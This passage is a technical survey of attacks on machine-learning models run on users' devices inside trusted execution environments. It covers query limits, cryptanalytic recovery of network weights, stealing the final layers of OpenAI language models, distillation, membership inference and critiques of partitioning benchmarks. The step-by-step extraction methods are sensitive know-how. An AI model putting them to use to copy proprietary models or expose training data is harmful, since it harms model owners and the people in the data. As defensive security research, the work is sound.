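A correct *y* always passes, and a wrong one almost always fails as long as *s* is secret. With 1,000 inputs and outputs, the check takes 2,000 multiplications instead of a million. But Zhang and colleagues say the TEE can run it periodically, so a false result between checks could get through. Sun and colleagues leave the correctness of GPU results out of ShadowNet's threat model but say a designer could add this kind of check.

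Mao and colleagues use "active" in a milder sense, for an attacker who can choose inputs freely and send any number of them. This attacker is stronger than one limited to a few hundred examples, but choosing inputs is still normal use of the model. The attacker also controls the GPU, but the description doesn't mention false results from it.

Most of these threat models don't cover attacks on the TEE itself. Sun, Zhang and Zhou and their colleagues explicitly exclude side channels, such as timing or power use, that can leak a computation's secrets. Mo, Mao and Zheng and their colleagues assume that the TEE keeps its contents hidden. If a side channel revealed the secret values behind a disguise, the attacker could remove the disguise however well it was designed.

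### Counting queries on the attacker's own device

An online service can see who sends each query, charge for it, slow down heavy users and close suspicious accounts. When the model runs on the attacker's own device, the main limit on queries is the model's speed. On Zhang and colleagues' desktop computer, TEESlice processed about 47 images a second for one model trained on CIFAR100, which has 50,000 training images. Their query limit, 1% of the size of the training set, would allow 500 queries, which would take about 11 seconds. The attacker could make about four million in a day. Partitioning speeds up queries for the attacker as well as for users, but even the fully shielded version, at about eight images a second, would allow more than 600,000 a day.

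An attacker may find suitable pictures harder to get than computing time, especially for a specialised medical task. This scarcity is a better argument for a small query budget than any rate limit. Zheng and colleagues are less optimistic that the attacker will lack data, and allow up to 10% of the original training data, with comparison runs at 1%. Zhang and colleagues included budgets of up to 30,000 queries in their statistical comparison of TEESlice with the black box.

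A larger query budget can make a leaky design look more secure. With few queries, a black-box attacker builds a poor copy, so any help from the offloaded weights is easy to see. With enough queries, the black-box copy may become nearly as good as the original, and the ratio between the two attacks then approaches 1.00 even if the offloaded part reveals everything.

Neither Zhang and colleagues' threat model nor Zhou and colleagues' includes a mechanism to enforce the query limit. The TEE would have to count the queries and, as with MLCapsule, would need a hardware counter or something similar to stop the owner from restoring an old count. It would also have to record each query before releasing the answer, or the attacker could get the answer and cut the power before the query was counted.

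The TEE's query count must apply to the whole device, because an attacker could otherwise run ten copies of the program or reinstall the app to reset the count. The company's server could prevent this by tracking devices when it hands out decryption keys. A daily allowance also needs a clock that the attacker cannot set, while a lifetime allowance would eventually lock out honest users. For a language model, the TEE should count tokens rather than prompts. Even with these measures, attackers could still pool the answers from a hundred phones that run the same model.

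TEESlice has a feature that could serve as a limit, although Zhang and colleagues introduced it for another reason. The TEE hides values from the GPU with single-use masks. The company can supply these in batches, and the TEE requests more when fewer than 5% are left. The company could refuse to send more to a device that used them suspiciously fast. The phone would then need to connect occasionally, and the TEE would still need protection against an attacker restoring an earlier state to make it reuse old masks. The design also allows the TEE to prepare its own masks, which would remove the limit.

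### How apps protect their models today

Most deployed apps seem to protect their models much less than these threat models assume. Sun and colleagues cite a study that found 41% of the models in mobile apps were stored unencrypted. Wang and colleagues reported a higher share, "most apps". Huang and colleagues list several tools that copy encrypted models from memory once the app has decrypted them.

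THEMIS is a tool that adds watermarks to models already inside apps, so that owners can later prove theft. It worked on 327 of 403 Google Play apps and failed on the others because they used unfamiliar decryption methods or were protected against repackaging. THEMIS has to open and rewrite a model to watermark it, so its success rate gives a rough idea of how many apps an outsider could open.

The two 2026 surveys give somewhat different impressions of how common isolation is. Tsiatsikas and colleagues write that existing deployments typically isolate the model in software or in a hardware enclave. Huang and colleagues say that mobile platforms still lack a widely adopted system for running models in a TEE, because such a system would have to support many model formats, frameworks and chips.

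Huang and colleagues consider attacks on a running model practical when attackers use their own specially prepared phones, but much harder when the target is someone else's phone or the isolated hardware itself. They also caution that stealing a model from an app is not easy, because some developers use custom encryption or frameworks that the usual tools don't recognise.

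## What a black box still gives away

Even a perfect partition lets the attacker see the model's answers, and because the model runs on their own device, they can collect as many as they like. An attacker can use these answers alone to train a useful imitation of a large network or recover the weights of a very small one. They can also get some evidence about who was in the training data, although researchers disagree about whether having the weights would give them more.

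### Three kinds of copy

A thief who wants a working product needs a surrogate with task accuracy, meaning that it gives correct answers. Someone who wants to study the victim's weaknesses needs a surrogate that gives the same answers as the victim, including the wrong ones, which is usually called fidelity. High accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity, because two classifiers can both be 90% accurate and still disagree on 20% of examples if they make their mistakes on different ones. The hardest goal is functional equivalence, which requires the two models to produce the same output on every possible input.

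In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) tried to copy models in two ways. The first, training on the victim's answers, worked against a model with several million weights that had been trained on a billion images, and cut the error rate of the attacker's own model by 10%. The copy didn't agree perfectly with the victim, and they argue that this method can't produce one that does, because training is partly random. Even GPU arithmetic varies slightly between runs, so training twice on the same data gives two different models. The second, calculating the weights directly, produced a copy that agreed with the victim on every test example, but they left scaling it up as an open problem.

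### Training on the victim's answers

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) describes the standard version of the first route. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim model's architecture or send images that resemble its training data. Orekondy and colleagues made a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for about $30 in queries.

For a single picture, a victim model that returns confidence scores might output 60% melanoma and 40% benign, while one that returns only labels would output just "melanoma". A label from a task with 100 classes carries at most log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, so the 500 queries that Zhang and colleagues allow yield at most about 415 bytes, far too little to determine millions of weights. The attack can still work because the public backbone supplies most of what the surrogate needs, and because an attacker who wants accuracy doesn't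 need the victim's exact weights.

### Calculating the weights from scores

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated a network's weights like the secret key of a cipher. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand an attacker who can choose the inputs. Nobody designs neural networks to withstand such an attacker, so Carlini and colleagues thought it would be very surprising if they did.

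Their attack uses the fact that a ReLU network's output changes at a constant rate until some neuron (one unit of a layer, with its own weights) switches between zero and a positive value, at which point the rate changes. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(3*x₁* + 6*x₂* − 3) and pass its result on with a weight of 5. The attacker sees only the final output *f*, to which other neurons also contribute.

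1. **Find a bend.** The attacker moves the input along a straight line and looks for a change in the slope of *f*. If *x₂* stays at 0, this neuron causes one at *x₁* = 1. Repeatedly narrowing the interval locates the point precisely.
2. **Measure the weights.** At the bend *x*, the attacker takes a small step *δ* in both directions and computes *f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2f(x)*. The neurons that don't switch cancel out, which leaves 5 × |3*δ₁* + 6*δ₂*|. A step of 0.1 in *x₁* gives 1.5 and a step of 0.1 in *x₂* gives 3, so the second weight is twice as large as the first. A step in both at once gives 4.5, the sum of the two, so the weights have the same sign.
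3. **Find the constant.** The neuron is at zero when the input is (1, 0), so with weights 1 and 2 the constant must be −1. The attacker never learns the true scale, but ReLU(*x₁* + 2*x₂* − 1) with an outgoing weight of 15 computes the same thing.
4. **Find the sign.** A neuron with weights −1 and −2 and constant 1 would bend in the same place. The measurements at the bend can't show which side the neuron is active on, so the attacker needs another test. One option is to push the neuron both ways and see which push affects the output more.
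5. **Move to the next layer.** Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute its results themselves and treat those as the inputs to the second. A first-layer neuron that is at zero reveals nothing about the weight that follows it, so the attacker has to combine several bends of the same second-layer neuron.

In 2020, this attack recovered a network with 100,000 weights that recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test set. The attack took about 3 million queries and less than an hour. But the time needed to find the signs grew exponentially with the number of neurons, and for several years attacks could not get past around the third hidden layer.

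In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) found two reasons for this. In deeper layers, the attacker often had too few independent equations and sometimes mistook a bend from a later layer for one in the layer under attack. After fixing both problems and improving the search for signs, they ran the whole attack on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. Recovering the MNIST version, which has only about 6,700 weights, took about 300 million queries and 1.75 hours.

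The attack recovered 99.7% of the weights that can affect the output of that network. But because of the missing weights, the copy was reliable on only about 75% of random inputs. With 16 neurons per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh hidden layer.

### Calculating the weights from labels

An attacker who sees only labels cannot measure the network's slope but can locate its decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs where the answer changes from one class to another. The attacker finds a point on it by taking two pictures with different labels and repeatedly testing the halfway point between them. In a ReLU network, the boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker follows the boundary to a bend, works out the direction perpendicular to the boundary on each side of the bend, and compares bends to see which belong to the same neuron.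 Several bends from one neuron determine its weights up to scale and sign.

Finding the sign was again the hard part. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports that a team that published a polynomial-time method in 2025 had tested sign recovery on trained networks only by looking inside them. The same team later demonstrated a black-box attack, but on an artificial network whose weights it had chosen to make the signs easier to find.

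Ito and colleagues' solution needs no extra queries. A neuron's weights affect the tilt of the boundary only on the side where the neuron is active. Over many bends, the angle between those weights and the perpendicular to the boundary therefore varies more on that side. About 50 bends per neuron are usually enough, compared with 100 to 1,000 for the earlier method. Ito and colleagues then ran the whole attack on trained networks, using MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures.

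| Work | Attacker sees | Victim | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Scores | 100,000 weights | 3 million | Extraction in under an hour |
| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues | Scores | Eight hidden layers of 8, digits | 300 million | Every relevant weight for 75% of inputs |
| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues | Scores | Eight hidden layers of 8, colour photos | 930 million | Every relevant weight for 73% of inputs |
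| Ito and colleagues | Labels | Four hidden layers of 16 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% and 100% agreement |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels | Six hidden layers of 16 | 106 billion | 99.7% and 99.9% agreement |

Ito and colleagues measured agreement on random noise, so the percentages don't directly measure how often the copies agree on pictures of digits or clothes. But the researchers recovered every neuron that was active on more than 1% of such inputs, with very small errors in the weights.

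### The distance to a deployed model

Ito and colleagues' networks have about 14,000 weights, while even MobileNet has 4.2 million. Zhang and colleagues measured 47 images a second for a partitioned classifier. At that rate, 5.3 billion queries would take about 3.6 years, and 106 billion would take about 71 years. Ito and colleagues' networks are small enough to run much faster, but larger networks would presumably need more queries and more time for each.

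The attacks also depend on conditions that a phone may not provide. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture, that the network is fully connected (every neuron receives all the previous layer's results), and that the input can be any list of numbers, as do Ito and colleagues. A TEE could accept only ordinary pictures, in which each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255. The attacks need precise arithmetic too, typically 64-bit. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) gives this as one reason the attacks don't apply to its larger convolutional networks, which use 16-bit numbers.

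Newer attacks relax some of these restrictions. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) recovered the architecture of small convolutional networks as well as the weights. A neuron in a convolutional layer depends only on a small patch of the input, so most of its recovered weights are zero. The size of the patch reveals the filter's size, and the distance between neighbouring patches reveals how far the filter moves at each step. Extracting one such network from its scores took 1.5 million queries and under three minutes, and the method also worked with labels. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended extraction to a variant of ReLU and to interfaces that return only the highest few scores. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*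 (2026) sped up the grouping of bends by several orders of magnitude.

Deeper layers are still hard to extract when the attacker sees only labels. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that the number of queries can grow exponentially in deeper layers, because some neurons are almost always active and rarely cause a bend. It proposes inferring these neurons' weights from bends in the next layer. Ito and colleagues used this method for some of the weights they were missing.

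For now, a label-only black box hides the weights of a realistic network because the attack takes too many resources, but no theorem guarantees that they will stay hidden. An attacker who can already read the first layers on the untrusted side could also skip recovering them.

### Language models

The last layer of a language model turns a list of *d* numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If *d* is 1,000 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each answer contains 50,000 scores, but they can vary in only 1,000 independent ways. An attacker who collects more than 1,000 complete lists of scores can calculate *d*. The attacker can also use these lists to calculate the last layer's weights, up to multiplication by an unknown *d*-by-*d* matrix whose effect the rest of the network could cancel.

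*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. It did not recover any earlier layers. The services didn't return complete lists of scores, but customers could raise the scores of chosen tokens, and the researchers used this to reconstruct the rest. OpenAI and Google later restricted the functions that made this possible.

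Copying a model's behaviour requires only its text output. The usual method, distillation, is to collect the model's answers to many prompts and fine-tune a smaller model on them. Early results were mixed. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) found that imitation models picked up ChatGPT's style well enough to impress human raters, but improved little on tasks that their training examples didn't cover.

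In 2025, DeepSeek had much better results when it distilled its own reasoning model, R1. It fine-tuned smaller public models on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had written. One of them, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, close to R1's own 79.8%. DeepSeek could use R1's full written reasoning and filter out bad examples, and an outsider might not get the same material. A phone generating ten tokens a second would also take about two and a half years to produce 800,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. An attacker who wanted only one narrow skill would need far fewer answers.

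### Changing the answers, or watching the questions

Owners can try to make each answer less useful to attackers, for example by rounding the confidence scores. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. For some models, attacks using scores rounded to two or three decimal places still did far better than attacks using only labels. For others, rounding to three or four places severely weakened the attack. Rounding also hides the tiny differences that cryptanalytic extraction measures, but later attackers overcame this by taking larger steps.

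Giving random wrong answers does little to protect a model if the attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that for two-class models, such noise increases the number of queries an attacker needs by only a logarithmic factor. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) offers a stronger guarantee. The server answers from a slightly different model, and the attacker can't get closer to the true model than that one is. The guarantee covers only attackers who train in the standard way, by minimising disagreement with the answers they received. Honest customers also get the altered answers.

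TraintoDefend, a defence from 2025, trains neurons to have similar weights, in the hope that they will switch together and blur each other's bends. In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that similar neurons need not switch together. The defence's main effect was to disrupt the step of the attack that sorts bends by neuron. With a better sorting rule, they raised recovery of the protected layer's weights, up to scale and sign, from 0% to 100% on all six networks they tested.

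An online service can also monitor queries for suspicious patterns. A useful monitor has to let honest customers through and stop anyone trying to copy the model. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) shows that no efficient monitor can guarantee both for models that a reasonably small decision tree can express. The proof relies on a common assumption in cryptography, that it is hard to recover a secret string of bits from noisy equations about it.

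The attack in the proof builds on covert learning, which Canetti and Karchmer introduced in 2021. The thief chooses queries that look random to any efficient observer, then combines the answers with a secret to recover the model. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) notes that analysing the query distribution alone can't efficiently stop such an attack. The result doesn't mean that every neural network can be stolen this way, and monitoring may still catch careless thieves.

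A hard limit on the number of queries avoids the problem, because it doesn't need to distinguish thieves from customers. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models that their owners can still control, includes a proof that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited queries and computing power. It also derives a cap. If the attacker learns from *N* random examples and the owner wants the copy to have an error above *ε*, then *N* must stay below

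*c* · (*d* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*²

Here *d* measures the complexity of the model class, *δ* is a probability of failure and *c* is a constant. Tolerating a copy with half the error would allow four times as many queries. Staying below the cap is necessary for safety but does not prove it. An attacker who chooses informative queries or starts from a good public backbone may need far fewer queries.

### Membership inference from labels

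The simplest label-only test is to guess that an example was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. If the model is right on all its training examples and on 80% of new ones, the guess is correct for every training example but for only 20% of the new ones. On an even mix of the two, it is correct 60% of the time.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo et al., 2021) showed that labels reveal more when an attacker queries altered versions of the same picture. The attacker can shift or rotate the picture, or look for the smallest change that flips its label. Networks tend to place their training examples further from the decision boundary, so a label that survives many changes suggests that the picture was in the training set. These attacks did about as well as earlier ones that used confidence scores, and they defeated several defences that hid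 or distorted those scores.

Relative accuracy in tests of partitioned models depends on how strong the black-box attack is. Zhang and colleagues measured 64% accuracy for an attack on exposed layers, which is a relative accuracy of 1.28 because their black-box attacker did no better than guessing, at 50%. If a better label-only attack reached 60%, the same 64% would give 1.07, although the attacker who sees the exposed layers might improve too.

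### Whether weights reveal more than the loss

The loss measures how badly a model does on an example. For a classifier, it is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the confidence score of the correct class. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) argues that the best possible membership test needs only the loss from the model. If so, hiding the weights of a model that already returns its scores does not make its training data any more private.

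The argument can be sketched with Bayes' rule. Training is partly random, so the same data could have led to many different sets of weights *θ*. Suppose that adding an example *z* to the data makes each outcome more or less likely according to how well it fits *z*, by a factor proportional to exp(−*ℓ(θ, z)*/*T*). Here *ℓ* is the loss and *T* expresses how random the training is. Then

Pr(*θ* | *z* was in the data) / Pr(*θ* | *z* was not) = exp(−*ℓ(θ, z)*/*T*) / *C(z)*

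where *C(z)* is the average of the same exponential over the weights that training without *z* could have produced. It allows for the fact that some examples are easy for every model. The victim's weights appear on the right-hand side only through the loss, so two victims with the same loss on *z* provide the same evidence. Attackers can't calculate *C(z)* exactly, because it averages over every possible trained model, so Sablayrolles and colleagues derived practical attacks from approximations.

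The conclusion depends on the assumed link between the training data and the final weights. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, showed that the conclusion doesn't hold for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. They proved that the optimal test for networks trained this way requires the weights, and built an attack that uses them.

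The attack relies on the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves as the weights change. The attacker multiplies the inverse of this matrix by the gradient of an example's loss, which is the direction of weight change that raises that loss fastest. The product estimates how far the example would have shifted the weights during training. Two examples with the same loss can shift the weights in very different directions, so an attacker who looks only at the loss misses part of the evidence. For a network with a million weights, the full Hessian has a trillion entries, so attackers compute only the products they need instead of writing out the matrix.

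*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still cites the older claim as a reason to study only black-box attacks. Suri and colleagues have the stronger theoretical case because their analysis addresses how people actually train networks. But a proof that the best attack needs the weights doesn't show how much more accurate the weights would make an attack on a particular model.

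If the model outputs only labels, hiding the weights should help whichever side is right. An attacker with all the weights can calculate the loss exactly, but the labels alone don't reveal it. Under Sablayrolles and colleagues' argument, shielding is pointless for privacy only if the owner releases the scores anyway.

### A limit that doesn't depend on hiding the weights

Differential privacy is applied during training, before anyone decides which parts of the model to shield, and it limits membership inference. A training method is *ε*-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e^ε*. The usual method limits how much each example can influence an update and then adds random noise, which makes the model somewhat less accurate.

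Suppose a fair coin decides whether a patient's picture goes into the training data, and the attacker has to guess the result. Before looking at the model, the odds are 1 to 1. The evidence can shift them to at most *e^ε* to 1, so the chance of a correct guess is at most

*e^ε* / (1 + *e^ε*)

The bound is about 52.5% at *ε* = 0.1, 73% at *ε* = 1 and 88% at *ε* = 2. At *ε* = 8 it is 99.97%, which rules out almost nothing. The owner would need an *ε* of about 0.58 to guarantee that no attack could exceed the 64% that Zhang and colleagues measured against exposed layers. Many practical methods satisfy a looser definition with a small extra probability *δ*, which raises the bound by *δ*/(1 + *e^ε*).

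The differential privacy bound applies to an attacker who can read every weight, so it would hold even if the partition failed completely. It protects only individual training records, so an attacker could still copy the model by training another one on its outputs.

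## Shielding selected layers or weights of a trained model

The simplest way to partition a trained model is to keep its most sensitive parts in the TEE and expose the rest. Designers have disagreed about which parts those are, and between 2020 and 2022 they proposed hiding the last layers, the first layers, the largest weights, a random selection of layers, or only the non-linear layers. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues attacked one design of each type and copied the models almost as well as if they could read every weight.

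### What each design hides, and why

DarkneTZ hides a network's last layers because earlier research found that the first layers learn general features, while the last ones learn details specific to the task, such as whose face is in a picture. The output layer also reveals the most about whether an example was in the training data. Mo and colleagues tested their design against a membership inference attack that uses each layer's outputs and the gradients of the loss. The attacker must compute those gradients backwards from the model's output, so hiding the output layer probably removes much of the information the attack needs. On a development board with TrustZone, hiding only this layer added 3% overhead, and using all the secure memory to hide layers added at most 10%.

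The argument for hiding the first layers comes from work on protecting users' data. *Serdab* (Elgamal and Nahrstedt, 2020) aims to protect homeowners who send video from their security cameras to a cloud company for analysis. The output of a network's first layer still looks much like the original picture, but the resemblance fades in later layers. Serdab therefore runs the early layers in an enclave until their output is sufficiently unlike the video frame, and can then run the rest on an untrusted processor. This reasoning doesn't apply when the attacker owns the device, because they already have the picture and want the weights.

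Magnitude, a design from 2022, hides the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values, along with the ReLU layers. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Magnitude's designers relied on the observation that disturbing a few weights can badly damage a network, and that large weights matter most. In the skin-picture network, the TEE would hold about four of Conv1's 432 weights and three of Conv2's 288. The other 713 are meant to be of little use without those seven.

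SOTER, also from 2022, puts a random 20% of the layers in the TEE and multiplies the weights of the others by secret numbers. If the secret number for a linear layer is 7, the layer's output is seven times too large, and the TEE can correct it by dividing by 7. The attacker doesn't have the layers in the TEE and doesn't know the true scale of the rest.

ShadowNet disguises all the convolutions and shields only the non-linear layers, so Sun and colleagues don't need to decide which weights are sensitive. The model's security depends instead on how hard the disguise is to remove.

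Zhang and colleagues chose these five to represent ten published designs. Going by Li and colleagues' descriptions, only five of the ten were designed to protect the model, while four others protect the user's input and one protects the output against hardware faults. Serdab is one of the four that protect input, so a successful extraction attack on it doesn't contradict Elgamal and Nahrstedt's claims. Mo and colleagues tested DarkneTZ against membership inference rather than extraction. The Magnitude, SOTER and ShadowNet papers did test extraction, but with attackers who made less use of public models.

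### Rebuilding the model from its exposed part

Zhang and colleagues' attack has three phases:

1. The attacker works out the victim's architecture, downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent one, and overwrites its weights with the victim's exposed weights. Wherever the TEE hides something, the public value stays. Against Magnitude, for example, the surrogate starts with 99% of its weights from the victim and 1% from the backbone. Against ShadowNet, the attacker first removes the disguise with the help of the public weights, which put more than 95% of the filters back in their correct positions.
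2. The attacker sends pictures to the victim, records the labels and trains the surrogate on them. The number of queries stays below 1% of the size of the victim's training set.
3. The attacker uses the surrogate to infer membership. The TEE withholds the victim's confidence scores, but the surrogate belongs to the attacker and returns scores freely. Using separate data of the same kind, the attacker trains a small classifier to recognise how scores differ between training examples and new ones, then applies it to the surrogate's scores. This works if the surrogate has inherited traces of the victim's training data along with the weights.

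The arguments for these designs help explain why the first phase is so effective. If the first layers are general, as Mo and colleagues assumed, the backbone's first layers should be good substitutes for the ones Serdab hides. If the last layers are specific to the task, the exposed layers just before DarkneTZ's hidden one probably already separate the classes fairly well, so a few hundred labels may be enough to train a replacement. Shielding the largest weights has a similar problem, because a weight that is large in the victim was probably large in the backbone too.

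The attack uses only part of what the attacker can see. With Serdab, the device's owner knows the picture that enters the shielded layers and can read the numbers they output. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a replacement for a shielded segment on these input-output pairs. Each picture would then provide thousands of numbers to learn from, rather than one label. The benchmark may therefore understate how much some of these designs reveal.

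### How the five designs fared

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16) on each of four datasets: CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), STL10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles) and UTKFace (faces labelled with one of four races). They shielded the last layer for DarkneTZ and the first four layers for Serdab, and used the designers' recommended settings for the other methods.

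The table below gives averages over the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang and colleagues report the average relative accuracies, and the percentages are simple averages of their individual results.

| Attack on | Surrogate's accuracy | Relative accuracy, extraction | Membership accuracy | Relative accuracy, membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully exposed model | 84% | 4.28 | 70% | 1.39 |
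| ShadowNet | 78% | 4.28 | 70% | 1.39 |
| Serdab | 79% | 4.03 | 67% | 1.34 |
| DarkneTZ | 78% | 3.92 | 64% | 1.28 |
| Magnitude | 76% | 3.91 | 62% | 1.25 |
| SOTER | 73% | 3.76 | 58% | 1.16 |
| Fully shielded model | 24% | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 |

On average, the surrogates came within 5 to 11 percentage points of the accuracy an attacker would get with the whole model. They also shared the victims' weaknesses. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10 with DarkneTZ, the victim misclassified every image altered to fool the surrogate, compared with 9% when the attacker built the surrogate from black-box access.

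ShadowNet's average of 4.28 for extraction seems to be a mistake, because the 12 accuracies behind it give 3.98. The difference matters little for the overall result, but the average hides an exception. On AlexNet with STL10, the surrogate was 36% accurate against ShadowNet and 38% against SOTER, while the fully exposed model reached 77%. An owner couldn't rely on this protection, because surrogates reached 89% against both designs with VGG16 on the same dataset.

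The ratios are also high partly because the black-box attacker did badly. On the two datasets with ten classes, its surrogates were 15 to 24% accurate, while guessing gives about 10%. In Zhou and colleagues' test with ViT-Base, the attacker with full access was only 1.32 times as accurate as the black-box attacker. The models differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a stronger black-box attack would probably have lowered all of Zhang and colleagues' ratios. It wouldn't have changed how close the attacks on the five designs came to the white-box result.

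### A stronger baseline for membership inference

For membership inference, the weak baseline affects the conclusion itself. Zhang and colleagues' black-box attacker scored 50% in all 12 cases. It built a surrogate from the public backbone and a few labels, and such a surrogate contains almost no trace of the victim's training data. The attacker also never queried the victim model with the image whose membership it was trying to infer.

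The simplest label-only test does ask, since it guesses membership from whether the victim's label is correct. The victims in this experiment were almost 100% accurate on their training pictures and 48 to 93% accurate on new ones. On an even mix of the two, which is what Zhang and colleagues used, the test's accuracy would be

½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

For AlexNet on CIFAR100, this is 76%, close to the 78% that Zhang and colleagues measured with the model fully exposed. The average over the 12 cases is 61%. The test needs only one query per picture, provided the attacker knows the correct label. It would work just as well if the whole model were in the TEE.

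Dividing by 61% instead of 50% would lower SOTER's relative accuracy from 1.16 to about 0.95 and DarkneTZ's from 1.28 to about 1.05. The fully exposed model would score only about 1.14. An attacker might do better by combining the simple test with the exposed weights, but the benchmark did not test this combination. The benchmark therefore gives strong evidence that the five designs make extraction easier, but much weaker evidence that SOTER, Magnitude or DarkneTZ reveals more about membership than a black box does.

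### Larger versions of the same models

Li and colleagues' 2024 paper extends the benchmark to 20 cases by adding ResNet34 and VGG19, larger versions of two of the original models. The five designs had relative accuracies of 3.85 to 4.56 for extraction, compared with 4.57 for the white-box baseline. For membership inference, the range was 1.16 to 1.36, compared with 1.37. The extension isn't independent confirmation, because it comes from the same research group and the first paper already had the additional results in an appendix. Zhou and colleagues' 2026 attack also suggests that disguising weights protects them poorly.

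The larger models also produced some strange results. With Magnitude hiding 1% of ResNet34's weights, the surrogate was 14% accurate on CIFAR10, close to the black-box attacker's 12%. On CIFAR100, a harder task, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17% for the black-box attacker. The same defense is unlikely to protect one model almost perfectly and the other hardly at all. More likely, the attacker's training went wrong on CIFAR10, in which case a more careful attacker could probably have succeeded.

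### Looking for a safe amount of shielding

An owner could respond by putting more of the model in the TEE. Zhang and colleagues tested this by shielding more layers from the back or the front, a larger share of the biggest weights, or a larger share of layers chosen at random. For each model and dataset, they looked for the setting that required the least arithmetic in the TEE while their attacks did no better than on the black box. They left out ShadowNet because it has no comparable setting to adjust.

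| What the TEE holds | Average share needed against extraction | Average share needed against membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Last layers | 82% | 17% |
| First layers | 95% | 68% |
| Largest weights | 91% | 56% |
| Random layers | 95% | 42% |

In 35 of the 48 extraction tests, only shielding the entire model worked. Over Li and colleagues' 20 cases, the share of arithmetic that had to be shielded against extraction was similarly high, averaging 82 to 97%. Partitioning saves little time at these levels. If the TEE is 30 times slower than the GPU, as Zhang and colleagues assume, a model with 82% of its arithmetic in the TEE would run about 21% faster than a fully shielded one. At 95%, the gain would be about 5%. These estimates ignore the time needed to move data between the TEE and the GPU.

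An owner also can't tell from the averages how much shielding a particular model needs. When the TEE held AlexNet's last layers, resisting extraction required running 39% of the arithmetic in the TEE on STL10 and UTKFace but 100% on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. When the largest weights were shielded, ResNet18 needed 61% on UTKFace and ResNet34 only 5%. When random layers of VGG16 were shielded, resisting membership inference required 0.1% on two datasets and 34% on the other two.

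Some of this irregularity may come from random variation in the attacks, and some from the coarse steps between settings. For the largest weights, Zhang and colleagues tried 1%, 10%, 30% and so on, so the true minimum could lie between two of their settings. But an owner would face the same difficulty, because the only way to find a safe setting would be to train the model, attack it at many settings and choose one where the attacks failed. A better attack could later make that setting unsafe.

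The results for membership inference partly support Mo and colleagues' idea that the last layers reveal the most about training data. Hiding one layer wasn't enough to bring the attack down to 50%, but hiding the last few took far less computation than hiding the first few. If the simple label-only test were the baseline, the owner would presumably need to shield even less.

### How fine-tuning spreads private information

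Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to the order of the steps. In all five designs, the owner fine-tunes the whole model on private data before deciding what to hide. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, so any part the owner exposes contains some of what the model learned from that data.

The toy classifier from the discussion of simulation shows how this happens. It has two weights, *a* in the exposed layer and *b* in the shielded one. Both start at their public value of 1, and the owner needs their product to be 1.2. Suppose that training minimises the squared error ½(*ab* − 1.2)². The gradients are

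for *a*: (*ab* − 1.2)·*b*

for *b*: (*ab* − 1.2)·*a*

Since *a* and *b* start equal, every training step changes them by the same amount, and both end up at √1.2, or about 1.095. An attacker who reads *a* from the GPU and uses the public value of *b* gets a product of 1.095, almost halfway from the public model to the private one, without making any queries. If they guess that training changed both weights equally, they can square *a* to recover 1.2 exactly. Shielding *a* instead of *b* wouldn't help, because the attacker could do the same with *b*.

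Training a real network spreads the changes less evenly across millions of weights, but the benchmark supports the same explanation. The black-box attacker and the attacker against DarkneTZ both start with the public backbone and the same small query budget. The main difference is that the second attacker can replace public weights with the victim's fine-tuned ones, which raised the surrogate's average accuracy from 24% to 78%. Copying the exposed layers would not have helped the attacker if fine-tuning had left them at their public values.

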